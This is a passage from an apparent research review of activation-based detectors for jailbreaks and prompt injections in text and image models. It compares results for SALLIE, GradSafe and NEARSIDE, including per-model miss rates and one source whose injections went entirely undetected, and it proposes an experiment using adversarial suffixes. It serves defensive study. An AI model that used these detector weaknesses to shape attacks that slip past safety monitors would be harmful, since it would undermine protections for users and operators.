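They also used the result to choose which layers to skip in a version of Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed. Skipping the layers where a prompt looked most like a jailbreak blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of ordinary prompts. They do not conclude that these layers cause jailbreaks, because a layer can hold information that separates two kinds of prompt without causing the model's answer.

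*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses the same detector design for text and images. The detector covers jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page). At each of several layers, it takes the hidden state of the last token, finds the most similar hidden states among about 65,000 stored examples, and computes the share that are malicious. The score is the average of these shares across the layers.

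Azov and colleagues set the thresholds to allow at most 0.1% false positives on validation data. On new data, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed | Image jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed | False positives, text | False positives, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Gemma-3 | 20% | 25% | 24% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
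| SmolVLM2 | 30% | 76% | 100% | 59% | 0.2% | 0% |

The 11% is more than a hundred times the researchers' target rate. On Gemma-3, the detector missed all 140 injections from one source, a failure that an average over sources would hide. On Phi-3.5, it caught all of them.

The settings carried over to a newer model, Gemma-4, better than these figures might suggest. Azov and colleagues kept the number of neighbours and the relative depth of the layers from the earlier models and adjusted only the threshold, though they had to recompute the stored hidden states for the same examples using Gemma-4. The F1 was 0.79 on text and 0.98 on images.

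Many of the image attacks in this test were pictures of written instructions rather than photographs with small pixel changes. Detecting them shows that a model represents a written request similarly as text and as a picture, but not that the detector would notice an adversarial photograph.

### Which signals have carried over

Activations have carried over far more than Shapley values or saliency maps. GeoDetect and NEARSIDE use them directly, response profiles are computed from them, and all the jailbreak detectors except GradSafe use hidden states or the outputs of attention heads. Activations suit these models because a single forward pass produces them before the model generates any text.

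Saliency has carried over only in altered forms. PIP's attention values show which parts of the image's representation the model draws on, but they aren't gradients, and the 32 image vectors don't correspond to fixed regions of the photograph. GradSafe uses gradients, but takes them with respect to the model's weights instead of its input. GradSafe's AUC in Liang and colleagues' tests ranged from 0.03 to 1.00, depending on the attack and the model.

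None of these detectors uses Shapley values, though some work on attacks uses them for other purposes. EnsembleSHAP, for example, ranks the words behind a decision. This can help someone investigate a text already known to be adversarial, but the method doesn't label texts as clean or attacked. Even an unaltered text has top-ranked words, so detection would require a further test of whether the top scores are unusual.

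### From attacked images to attacked text

Models that take several kinds of input allow the strictest test of transfer. In LLaVA, images and text pass through the same layers and produce hidden states of the same size, so a detector trained on adversarial images could run unchanged on adversarial text. A brief search found no published test of this kind, either from images to text or from images to sound.

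SALLIE comes close to testing whether detection carries over between text and images, but its stored examples include both, and pooling them doesn't guarantee that one helps with the other. If prompts and images occupy separate regions of the hidden-state space, a prompt's nearest neighbours will all be prompts, and SALLIE will in effect be two separate detectors. Removing all the text attacks from the stored examples and then testing on text would show whether anything carries over from images.

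Liang and colleagues' detector worked on both noisy images and disguised requests without training on either. It may have been detecting the harmful request present in every attack. Azov and colleagues also mention OMNIGUARD, a 2025 method that builds safety classifiers from representations shared across languages and kinds of input. It, too, classifies content by whether it is safe.

NEARSIDE would suit the missing experiment. One could learn its direction from attacked images in LLaVA, then score text prompts that end in an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens optimised to make the model comply. Successful suffixes should score high if the direction reflects a shift towards harmful answers, but no higher than ordinary prompts if it reflects pixel noise. Including suffixes that failed to change the answer, and harmful requests with no suffix, would show whether the detector was responding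 to the attack, to its success or only to the topic.
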